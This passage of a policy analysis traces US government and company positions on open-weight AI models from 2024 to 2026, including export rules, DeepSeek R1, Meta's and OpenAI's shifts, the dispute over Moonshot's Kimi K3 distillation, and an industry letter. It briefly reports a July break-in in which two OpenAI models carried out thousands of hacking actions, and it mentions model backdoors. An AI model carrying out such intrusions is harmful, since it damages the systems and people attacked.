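By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The opponents of SB 1047 had asked for federal rules in place of state ones. The draft would provide them, but it would also give the federal government a power to stop releases like the one those opponents had helped to defeat in California.

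## DeepSeek and the companies that changed position in 2025

Competition with China gave both sides of the dispute an argument. Opponents of open weights could argue that publishing American weights might help a rival, and supporters could argue that the world might build on Chinese models if American companies did not publish theirs. By the summer of 2025 the US government had adopted the supporters' argument. At about the same time Meta, the main American publisher of weights, became more cautious about releasing them, and OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

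### Llama and the US military

On November 4, 2024, Meta announced that US defence and national-security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, although its usage policy otherwise banned military applications. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Another partner, Scale AI, was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg expected the world to settle on one open standard for AI "whether the United States engages or not", as it had with Linux and Android, and he wanted that standard to be American.

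Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta replied that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in technology. Despite the timing, Meta had probably begun planning the defence announcement before the report, because recruiting 14 partners would take longer than a weekend. In July, Zuckerberg had already argued that closing American models would put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage and would not keep the models from China, because spies could steal them.

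Meyer (2024), writing in Fortune, doubted that Meta could persuade the US government that a truly open standard served national security. The government's next decision partly supported this doubt.

### The January 2025 export rule

In its last full week, the Biden administration issued the first US export controls on model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to send some closed weights abroad and limited exports of advanced chips. The bureau feared that adversaries would use the most powerful models for weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance. A single theft would be enough to give them a model, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly.

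| What crosses the border | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations, sent to a company based in one of 18 allied or partner countries and territories | No, if the recipient takes set security measures |
| The same weights sent to a company based elsewhere, other than an American one | Yes, and the bureau would normally refuse |
| Closed weights of a model weaker than the best published one | No |
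| Published weights, whatever the training computation | No |
| Answers from a closed model, through an API | No |

The rule would have required a developer to get permission to send powerful weights to one Indian company's secure data centre, but not to post them on the internet for everyone. The bureau defended this exemption by saying that it does not usually control published material, that no open-weight model was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It judged that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks, and it promised to keep watching, as NTIA had recommended six months earlier.

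The January rule's exemption for weaker closed models followed the logic of marginal risk. Nobody has a reason to steal weights when better ones are free, so each improvement in open models would have released more closed models from control. Models released under restrictive licences, such as Llama's, might not have counted as published. Meyer had pointed out that open-source encryption escapes export controls only if people may pass it on without restriction, and the January rule relied on a similar definition of publication.

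### DeepSeek R1 and the end of the rule

DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, five days after the rule appeared and on the day President Trump took office. Within a week, Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of value of any company in US stock market history, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Investors feared that demand for expensive chips would fall if a Chinese startup could build such a model cheaply.

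R1 weakened the case for withholding American weights, which depends on Chinese developers needing them. Many of those developers had at first built on Llama, but DeepSeek had trained its own base model. It had also used only about a thirtieth of the computation at which the export rule applied, so the rule would not have covered R1 even without the exemption for published weights. Advocates of restriction then shifted their attention to closed models. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which is a reason to guard closed models but not much of a reason to restrict published ones.

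American politicians reacted to R1 in different ways. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Senator Hawley, who had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak in 2023, introduced a bill to ban importing AI technology from China and exporting it there. Congress did not pass the bill in 2025.

On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the export rule. The law firm Steptoe noted that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security would stop enforcing it while working on a replacement. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited burdens on companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries, but did not mention DeepSeek or open weights. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence of R1's political effect. It helped developers of powerful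 closed models but did nothing for publishers of weights, whom the rule had exempted.

### What the Action Plan changed

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy in AGORA's database of AI policies, reproduces the passage on open models in full. The passage begins with benefits that supporters of openness had cited for years, such as startups' independence, control of sensitive data and access for researchers. It adds that open models could become global standards in business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value", and concludes that America needs "leading open models founded on American values". The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer", but says the government "should create a supportive environment for open models".

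The plan's support for open models was modest. It proposed a better market for computing power, more resources for academic researchers and a new research strategy. It also called for NTIA to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. In 2024, NTIA had considered promoting openness but chose to monitor the risks instead.

Biden's officials had also let developers decide whether to publish weights and exempted published weights from export controls. Trump's officials had a new reason for supporting openness, which was to compete with China. Biden's had mainly asked whether the benefits of open weights exceeded the risks. Under the framework, this was a minor policy change, even though a new administration had taken over and R1 had shocked the market.

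Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) interprets the passage as an attempt to reverse the spread of models like DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen. That is plausible, although the passage doesn't mention China or either company. Chinese models were spreading. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers, and that Qwen overtook Llama in September as the most downloaded family of language models.

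Members of the administration still disagreed. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some officials worried about how much China gained from knowledge Americans shared. Companies that depend on openness welcomed the new emphasis. In VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, presented open source as a key strategy for winning the race with China.

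The race was also an argument for releasing closed models. In June 2026, after the White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks warned against abandoning the previous year's "pro-innovation" strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

By then some writers were also combining the China argument with concern for safety. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that open weights carry extra risks, but argues that a ban would leave the market to Chinese models with weaker protections. He wants American developers, who have more computing power for safety research, to invent safeguards that are hard to remove and spread them through their own releases. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards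 for performance and safety. The proposal depends on research that has not yet succeeded, and Chinese developers could ignore the results, but it gives people who worry about misuse a reason to support releasing model weights.

### Meta and OpenAI

Neither R1 nor the Action Plan moved American companies in a single direction.

| Date | Outside events | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | – | Zuckerberg defends open source; Llama 3.1 | – |
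| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Zuckerberg tells investors that open source is still right | Sam Altman says the company has been on the wrong side of history |
| March–April 2025 | – | Llama 4 disappoints developers | Altman promises an open-weight model |
| June 2025 | Baidu, long an advocate of closed models, publishes weights | Large investment in Scale AI and a new laboratory | First delay |
| July 2025 | Action Plan | Zuckerberg urges care about what to publish | Second delay |
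| August 2025 | – | – | gpt-oss |
| April 2026 | – | Muse Spark, closed | – |
| August 2026 | – | Glimmer, a small open model | – |
| October 2026 | – | Muse Spark Open; the stronger Muse Wonder stays closed | – |

In his July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that open models would stop a few companies from controlling AI and free Meta from depending on a rival's platform the way it depended on Apple's phones. He said publishing the models cost Meta little because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". But in an interview that April, he had said Meta would stop publishing its models if their abilities changed qualitatively and releasing them no longer seemed responsible.

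On January 29, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that R1 had strengthened his conviction about open models, and that the global open standard should be American. In April, Llama 4 disappointed developers, and Meta postponed the largest version. In June, the company invested about $14 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new "superintelligence" lab. The New York Times reported in mid-July that the lab's leaders had discussed switching to a closed model. Meta replied that its position had not changed. On July 30, a week after the White House endorsed open models, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

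The setback, the investment and the reported discussion all came before he publicly expressed caution. Safety may still have been one of the reasons, since he had raised the possibility in 2024 and models had become more capable. But he cited no test or incident in his letter to explain the timing.

Meta's lobbying hardly changed. Its *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025), published that September, still argued that "widespread adoption of open source models like Llama will be essential" to American leadership and endorsed the Action Plan.

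Meta's partial return to openness in 2026 came with conditions. On August 10 Zuckerberg promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. He presented this as a challenge to Chinese models and asked Washington to rethink its policies on training data and distillation (Sunil, 2026, *Meta to release new AI model's weights*). Three weeks later Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish that model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

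Meta released the promised weights on October 15. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave the model extra safety training and reported that it met the thresholds in the company's own risk framework. The licence lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use.

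Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treats the release as a reversal. The reversal was partial, because Meta had just launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Wang said Meta generally withholds its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance. Kitson adds that Zuckerberg had recently suggested it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

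Kitson also connects the release to the EU's exemption for open-source models. The exemption may help explain Glimmer, which has an Apache 2.0 licence. It does not explain Muse Spark Open well, because the Commission's guidelines rule out licences that restrict commercial use.

OpenAI moved towards openness faster, and R1 probably had more to do with it. On January 31, 2025, four days after Nvidia's fall, Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing the strategy was not the highest priority. On March 31 he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model within months and said the company had considered one for a long time, so R1 may have revived an old idea. The Action Plan can't have been the cause, because it appeared less than two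 weeks before the model's release, after OpenAI had postponed the model twice, the second time for more safety tests.

During those months OpenAI cited competition with China to support both a ban on some Chinese models and the release of its own open models. Both policies would have drawn users away from DeepSeek. In March OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was under state control, and proposed that the United States and its allies ban Chinese models that endangered privacy or security. In August it presented its open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, as a chance for the world to build on American technology.

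The release posed little threat to OpenAI's main business. Two days later, the company launched a stronger model, GPT-5, as a closed service. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above gpt-oss-120b by December 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They caution that developers can game such rankings, but the gap was wide enough to suggest that OpenAI had not published its best work. Meta and OpenAI had started from opposite positions but reached much the same policy of selling their best model and publishing a weaker one.

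### Amazon

Amazon's interest in open weights is easier to identify, because it rents out computers and designs its own chips. It was late to sign the industry's July 2026 letter defending open weights. Then, on December 1, it released Ergo, which Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) describes as the company's first in-house open-weight model. Amazon may already have been developing Ergo when it signed, because a model with 1.1 trillion parameters takes a long time to build.

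Amazon (2026) said customers wanted a model they could run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that they particularly wanted one from an American provider. On Amazon's private coding test, Ergo solved 65% of tasks, compared with 59% for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 85% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. Ergo also cost about a tenth less per task than Kimi, but Kimi did better on several public tests, including the coding benchmark DeepSWE.

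Customers can download Ergo for free, but the fastest version runs only on Amazon's chips. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that this version produces 2,200 tokens per second, compared with more than 400 for the standard service. The free model can therefore bring in paying customers for Amazon's hardware. It also gives Amazon an alternative to Chinese models whose developers want a share of hosting revenue, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also sells Anthropic's closed models, so it earns money whichever kind of model its customers prefer.

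### Belief or interest?

The three companies' interests explain their record better. The fairest test uses an interest described in advance, as when Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta could afford to publish its models because it did not sell access to them. If that was the reason, Meta should have become more restrictive once it started selling access. By October 2026 it was offering Muse models through its own API, keeping its most advanced model closed and limiting commercial use of the one it published. The prediction held, although Zuckerberg had already become cautious about publishing models in 2025, when Meta was only beginning to sell access.

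The responses to R1 are harder to explain by interest alone, because the same release seems to have drawn OpenAI towards publishing model weights while Meta moved away from doing so within six months. The likely reason is that the companies started from different positions. Meta had hoped to set the world's open standard, and publishing became less valuable to it as Chinese models took over that role. OpenAI had no position in open models to protect, and free Chinese models threatened to draw developers away from it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody proposed it beforehand, so it deserves less weight than the test of Zuckerberg's claim.

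Belief still explains some of what happened. Zuckerberg warned against concentrated control of AI in both 2024 and 2026, though Meta closed its best models in between. Meta also kept asking governments to support open models while it was becoming less willing to publish its own. This fits the framework, which concerns public policy, because Meta's allies in Washington stayed much the same while its products changed. It also fits Pechmann and Hinkel's finding, since the companies revised their arguments about safety and freedom more readily than they gave up revenue.

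Purposive groups changed much less. The Open Source Initiative had supported open models in the NTIA inquiry, and in 2025 its *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* pointed readers to the government's new support. The group also kept insisting that Llama was not open source, a complaint that a trade association would have had little reason to make, since Meta was then the most powerful American company on the group's side of the dispute.

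MIRI is a stronger case, because it did not soften its demands as government policy moved against it. In 2024 it asked developers to publish later models only if they were confident the models were safe. In September 2025, after the release of R1 and the Action Plan, its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, open or closed.

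These groups were not tested in the same way as the companies, because neither would have lost a product by keeping its position. OpenAI is an example of what can happen when a purposive group comes to depend on a product. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit that encouraged its researchers to publish, and it added a for-profit arm in 2019. In 2020 it kept GPT-3's weights private, partly to fund its research.

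## The White House debate over Chinese open models in 2026

The Trump administration endorsed open models in July 2025, but some of its officials looked for ways that year to keep Chinese models out of American companies. Under the advocacy coalition framework, people in the same government can belong to opposing coalitions.

### The measures dropped in 2025

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published in July 2026, lists four measures that officials had considered the year before. The list comes from two unnamed sources close to the administration.

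| Measure | Who considered it | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List additions | Commerce Department | Put several Chinese AI labs on the list of foreign organisations to which controlled American goods and technology cannot go without a licence |
| Security advisory | National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director | Warned American companies about Chinese labs |
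| Order on hosting | White House | Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce Department | Turned the department's powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models |

The order on hosting would have put the burden on companies that American courts can reach. A cloud company would have had to vouch for weights it had not trained, much as SB 1047 would have made developers answer for copies that strangers had modified. The effect of adding the labs to the Entity List is less certain. The list governs what Americans send to an organisation, and someone who downloads published weights sends nothing. Axios's source thought a listing would effectively cut off American access to the labs' models, but it would probably have worked mainly by making companies' lawyers wary.

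Axios reported that officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation killed all four measures. The only person it named on that side was Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, and it did not report what he did about each measure. David Sacks, the president's AI "czar" in 2025, had long argued for light regulation and was probably on the same side. One anonymous source also said that leading AI labs or their allies brought officials a new idea for banning open models every three to five months. That would fit the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory, but the claim comes from only one person, who may have opposed the bans.

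By the summer of 2026, the officials who had protected open models had less formal power. Sacks had left the czar's post to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and Krishnan was due to leave by the end of June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that influence was passing to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, an ally of Sacks and Krishnan, remained. If the outcome depended on personnel, the 2025 measures should now have had a better chance.

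### Executive Order 14409

That spring, officials were more worried about American models than Chinese ones. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed them, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reports that Wiles and Sacks played this down, and that Hassett later said nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy. Sacks thought American labs were the wrong target. He told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, so the country should strengthen its computer systems now.

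Trump planned to sign an executive order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the version he signed on June 2 as scaled back. The draft already presented its reviews as voluntary, according to The Washington Times (2026), but the signed order added an explicit ban on treating them as a licensing requirement.

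The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to create:

- a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the NSA would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models"
- a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help to choose those partners

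The order rules out using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models. It never mentions open weights, but "publication" and "distribution" describe what open-weight developers do.

The ban applies only to one section of the order, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have. Lutnick used such a power the same month, when he signed a letter placing export controls on Anthropic. The company had to take down its Fable and Mythos models, and Axios judged that Lutnick had effectively created a licensing regime. The order would not have stopped him from putting a Chinese lab on the Entity List either.

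### Kimi K3 and the accusation of theft

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. In blind comparisons, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable, according to Fortune (2026), which also reported that the American companies Cursor and DoorDash already used earlier Kimi models.

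In a July 17 post, Sacks called the result "concerning" and blamed American policy, including a recent push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that failed independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* treats his post as a possible reply to that proposal. On July 19, Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs were "already a duopoly" by revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

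By then rumours were spreading that Moonshot had distilled K3 from another company's model. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied it on the morning of July 21. He credited changes to the model's design and training, including a method that he said got as much from 20 trillion tokens of training data as other methods did from 40 trillion. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) also reports that Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, criticised K3 on the grounds that open-weight models reduce the commercial return on frontier models. Ball accepted, however, that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

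Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the official accusation on July 22, a day after Moonshot's denial. He wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He alleged that the company had built an internal platform that switched between several access methods to avoid detection. He also wrote that Moonshot had trained models on advanced Nvidia GB300 servers that it had either newly acquired or used through Thailand. He did not explain how the government got this information, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

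Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called Chinese companies' distillation a "heist", and Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when it amounted to theft.

On July 23, several AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). They pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The same day, British and American government testers jointly reported that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models.

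### How strong was the evidence?

The accusation was that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's answers, and that this amounted to stealing American technology. Moonshot had faced similar complaints before. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*, 2026). In April the State Department ordered its diplomats to draw attention to alleged theft by Chinese companies, including Moonshot, according to a cable seen by Reuters (Acharya and Chiacu, 2026).

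Anthropic named Moonshot again in a September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Moonshot was one of seven China-based labs whose alleged attacks Anthropic said it had disrupted, according to a Reuters story carried by WDEZ. Anthropic can see its own traffic, so its account deserves some weight, but it competes with Moonshot. Traffic from fraudulent accounts also does not show how much the answers from Anthropic's models improved K3.

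Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied to Kratsios that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 came out on July 15, so the accusation would mean Moonshot had trained a frontier model in 15 days. China's Ministry of Commerce also cited the short interval. The timing is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from scratch out of Fable's answers, but it does not rule out a smaller role for them. Some people could use Fable before the government forced its withdrawal in June, and a developer can add another model's answers in the last stages of training. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models.

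The chief executive of a security company told CyberScoop that someone who copies a model's behaviour also copies its skill at finding weaknesses in software. K3's poor results on the hacking tests are therefore indirect evidence against wholesale copying of Fable, although Fable's safeguards may have kept the most useful answers on hacking from anyone who tried to copy it. Ball's concession is perhaps stronger evidence, since he worked for a company that stood to gain if people believed the accusation. On the public evidence, Moonshot may well have used some of Fable's answers, but they probably do not explain most of K3's ability.

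Whether such use is theft depends partly on the means. Anthropic's complaint in February was about fake accounts and broken terms of service, not copyright. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the Chinese ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. It also called the American position a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In at least one similar public case, the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the training data for its Inkling model, Fortune reported. But Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so nobody needs a fake account to use them.

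### The options and the officials

The threats of July 22 concerned theft, but officials were also discussing broader restrictions. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick spent weeks debating whether to intervene more aggressively in the market for open models. The newspaper relied on more than half a dozen current and former officials from government and industry. Five of them said the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. Officials also discussed which models federal agencies could use.

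The blacklist resembles the Entity List proposal of 2025, and the cloud ban goes further than the old order on hosting. Multiple streams theory predicts this reuse of old proposals. The simplest version of the personnel explanation fits the evidence less well, because the hawks did not get their restrictions that summer even though they had gained influence and K3 had given them an opportunity.

| Official | Public position or action | What unnamed sources add |
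|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Regulation helps China, and closed labs want to eliminate open competition | His concerns led Trump to drop the May draft |
| Michael Kratsios | Open models and ordinary distillation are good, but covert distillation on an industrial scale is theft | – |
| Scott Bessent | The government may punish theft with sanctions or the Entity List | Debated broader restrictions; clashed with the National Cyber Director, who thought the Treasury too involved in AI |
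| Howard Lutnick | Signed the June letter that put export controls on Anthropic | Debated broader restrictions |
| Susie Wiles | Played down the idea of FDA-style approval | Debated broader restrictions; took seriously Bessent's fears about Mythos and the financial sector |

Reports of the debate do not show which side Wiles, Bessent or Lutnick took. Lutnick's export controls on Anthropic show that he was willing to restrict an American closed model, but not that he wanted to restrict Chinese open ones. Only Sacks and Kratsios had publicly stated positions on openness, and they differed mainly in emphasis. Sacks saw the main danger in American closed labs and the regulators who might help them, while Kratsios criticized Moonshot.

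The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security, and that the administration backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley. If so, Sacks's suspicion of the closed labs was more than a "devil shift", the tendency to exaggerate opponents' malice and power. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had not been involved in any talks with the administration about banning Chinese open models. He also said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's, which would be an odd thing to say if OpenAI were campaigning against them.

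Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who led the companies' public defence of open models, met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick at the end of July. Diplomacy may also explain the retreat. Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States in September, and industry officials expected no hard measures before then. The Chinese ministry had promised to take "all measures necessary" if the United States caused substantial harm to Chinese interests. Industry and diplomatic pressure both favoured delay, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

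### The August framework

Officials finished the voluntary review framework by the August 1 deadline, a White House official told Semafor, and presented it to companies on August 4. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia attended. The White House did not publish the document, but people briefed on it described its contents to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). They said it defines a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either condition. They also said it excludes open models and specifies that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption.

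During the review, which lasts up to 30 days, the developer stores the model in a high-security environment, limits its employees' access and keeps detailed logs of who uses it. An open model could meet these conditions before release, when it is on its developer's servers like any other model, though they would be pointless after publication. Exempting open models therefore means losing a chance to find a danger before the weights are public.

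The exemption had less to do with Moonshot than the timing suggests. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for K3 or for Alibaba's Qwen. A Chinese lab has no reason to hand an unreleased model to the American government. The direct gains went to American developers that publish weights, such as Nvidia and Meta, which avoided both the review and the risk that it would become compulsory in practice. Economic interest can explain the exemption as easily as a belief in openness can.

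The incident that most worried officials that summer also involved closed models. Two OpenAI models had carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days in a July break-in, and Hugging Face published an analysis of it on the day of the meeting.

This victory for openness was provisional, because officials at the meeting told companies that they might bring open models into the framework later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. People on both sides of politics also objected to the decision to withhold the framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, called it disappointing, and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question.

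### Theft, openness and the advantage to China

Kratsios had given officials the reasoning to threaten Moonshot and defend open models in the same week. In his July 22 post, he wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem" and condemned only the covert, large-scale kind. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that officials treated small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development, and industrial-scale distillation through fake accounts or evasive access as theft.

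In the terms of the advocacy coalition framework, this kept a policy core belief, that developers should be free to publish weights, and added a secondary belief about how to punish a particular offence. It also suited both camps, because officials who feared China could still pursue sanctions, and companies that published weights could support action against theft without risking their own releases.

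In practice the two objections are harder to separate. If the government put Moonshot on the Entity List for distilling Fable, American companies might stop using K3 even if its weights were still free to download. One person who spoke to Axios in July thought a formal ban was unnecessary, because procurement rules, threats and public pressure would push companies away from Chinese models more slowly but more durably. The distinction also doesn't address other worries, such as hidden backdoors, which would be just as serious in a model trained without such distillation.

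Other critics thought the August framework was too gentle on China. Kyle Chan of Brookings noted a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones, so exempting the best open models largely benefits Chinese ones. To him, the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed AI developers more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the exemption could give Chinese companies a boost that officials probably did not want. Axios reported both men's comments in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

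The objection is right about the direction of the effect, but the effect is probably small. The framework is voluntary, and officials asked companies to submit models close to release, so some reviews may overlap with work developers would have done anyway. At worst, a review would delay a release by the full 30 days, almost a third of the 95 days by which K3 trailed the best closed models when it came out. But labs can't distil a closed model until its developer releases it, so the delay would also hold up the Chinese labs that the White House accused of copying.

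## Who signed the July 2026 letter on open weights, and who did not

Twenty-five companies and organisations published a three-page letter on July 24, 2026, asking American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Two days earlier, the White House had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X. By August 3 more than 270 organisations had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but Anthropic had not.

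The letter helps show what a group of allies could agree to say in public and which subjects they avoided. Like the public statements of 2023, it is weak evidence of coordination.

### The arguments and requests

The launch version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose shared code now supports most of the internet. The signatories wanted the United States to build AI on a similar foundation. They argued that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier-model prices for every task. They also argued that competition among developers, chipmakers and cloud companies would lower costs and spread the gains, and that customers could keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

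Supporters of openness had made similar points to NTIA in 2024. The letter's security argument is more contested. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of what they publish and nobody can easily trace modified versions. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They added that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in an open model, whereas a closed one can fail without anyone outside the company noticing.

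The comparison with open-source software supports only part of this argument. When researchers find a flaw in shared code, its maintainers publish a fix, and users install it because they want to be safe. The same can happen when researchers find a hidden backdoor in a model. But a fix doesn't prevent misuse, because someone who wants a dangerous model will keep the old version.

The signatories asked the government to:

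- give startups and researchers more access to computing power
- invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods
- avoid "premature restrictions on open models"
- deal with unlawful copying of closed models through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", without sweeping limits on distillation

The 2025 AI Action Plan already contained something like the first request. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) called the signatories' support for distillation the only surprising part of the letter. Yet the signatories distinguished legitimate from covert distillation in nearly the same way Michael Kratsios had two days earlier. Their main demand was to avoid premature restrictions, but they did not explain when a restriction would stop being premature. They did want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which, like NTIA's marginal-risk test, puts the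 burden of proof on those who want limits.

### What the signatories left out

The letter appeared while officials were debating restrictions on Chinese models, but it does not mention China or Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. This omission probably made the alliance larger. A company could sign because it used Chinese models, or because it wanted American ones to replace them. In a separate July letter, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, proposed both banning government contractors from using Chinese models and supporting an open AI ecosystem in the United States. Someone who shared his view could accept most of the companies' letter, and so could OpenAI, which in 2025 had asked for a ban on Chinese models that endangered privacy or security.

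The signatories' examples of danger all concern computer security. They did not mention biological weapons or the possibility of an AI system escaping human control. They took no position on compulsory testing before release and avoided the subject of licences, on which publishers and cloud companies have opposing interests. Nobody who signed promised to publish any weights, so a lab could sign without changing its products.

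### From 25 names to more than 270

| Date (2026) | Signatories | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 24 | 25 | Launch, without OpenAI, Google, Amazon or Anthropic |
| July 25 | 50 | OpenAI joins, followed by Google |
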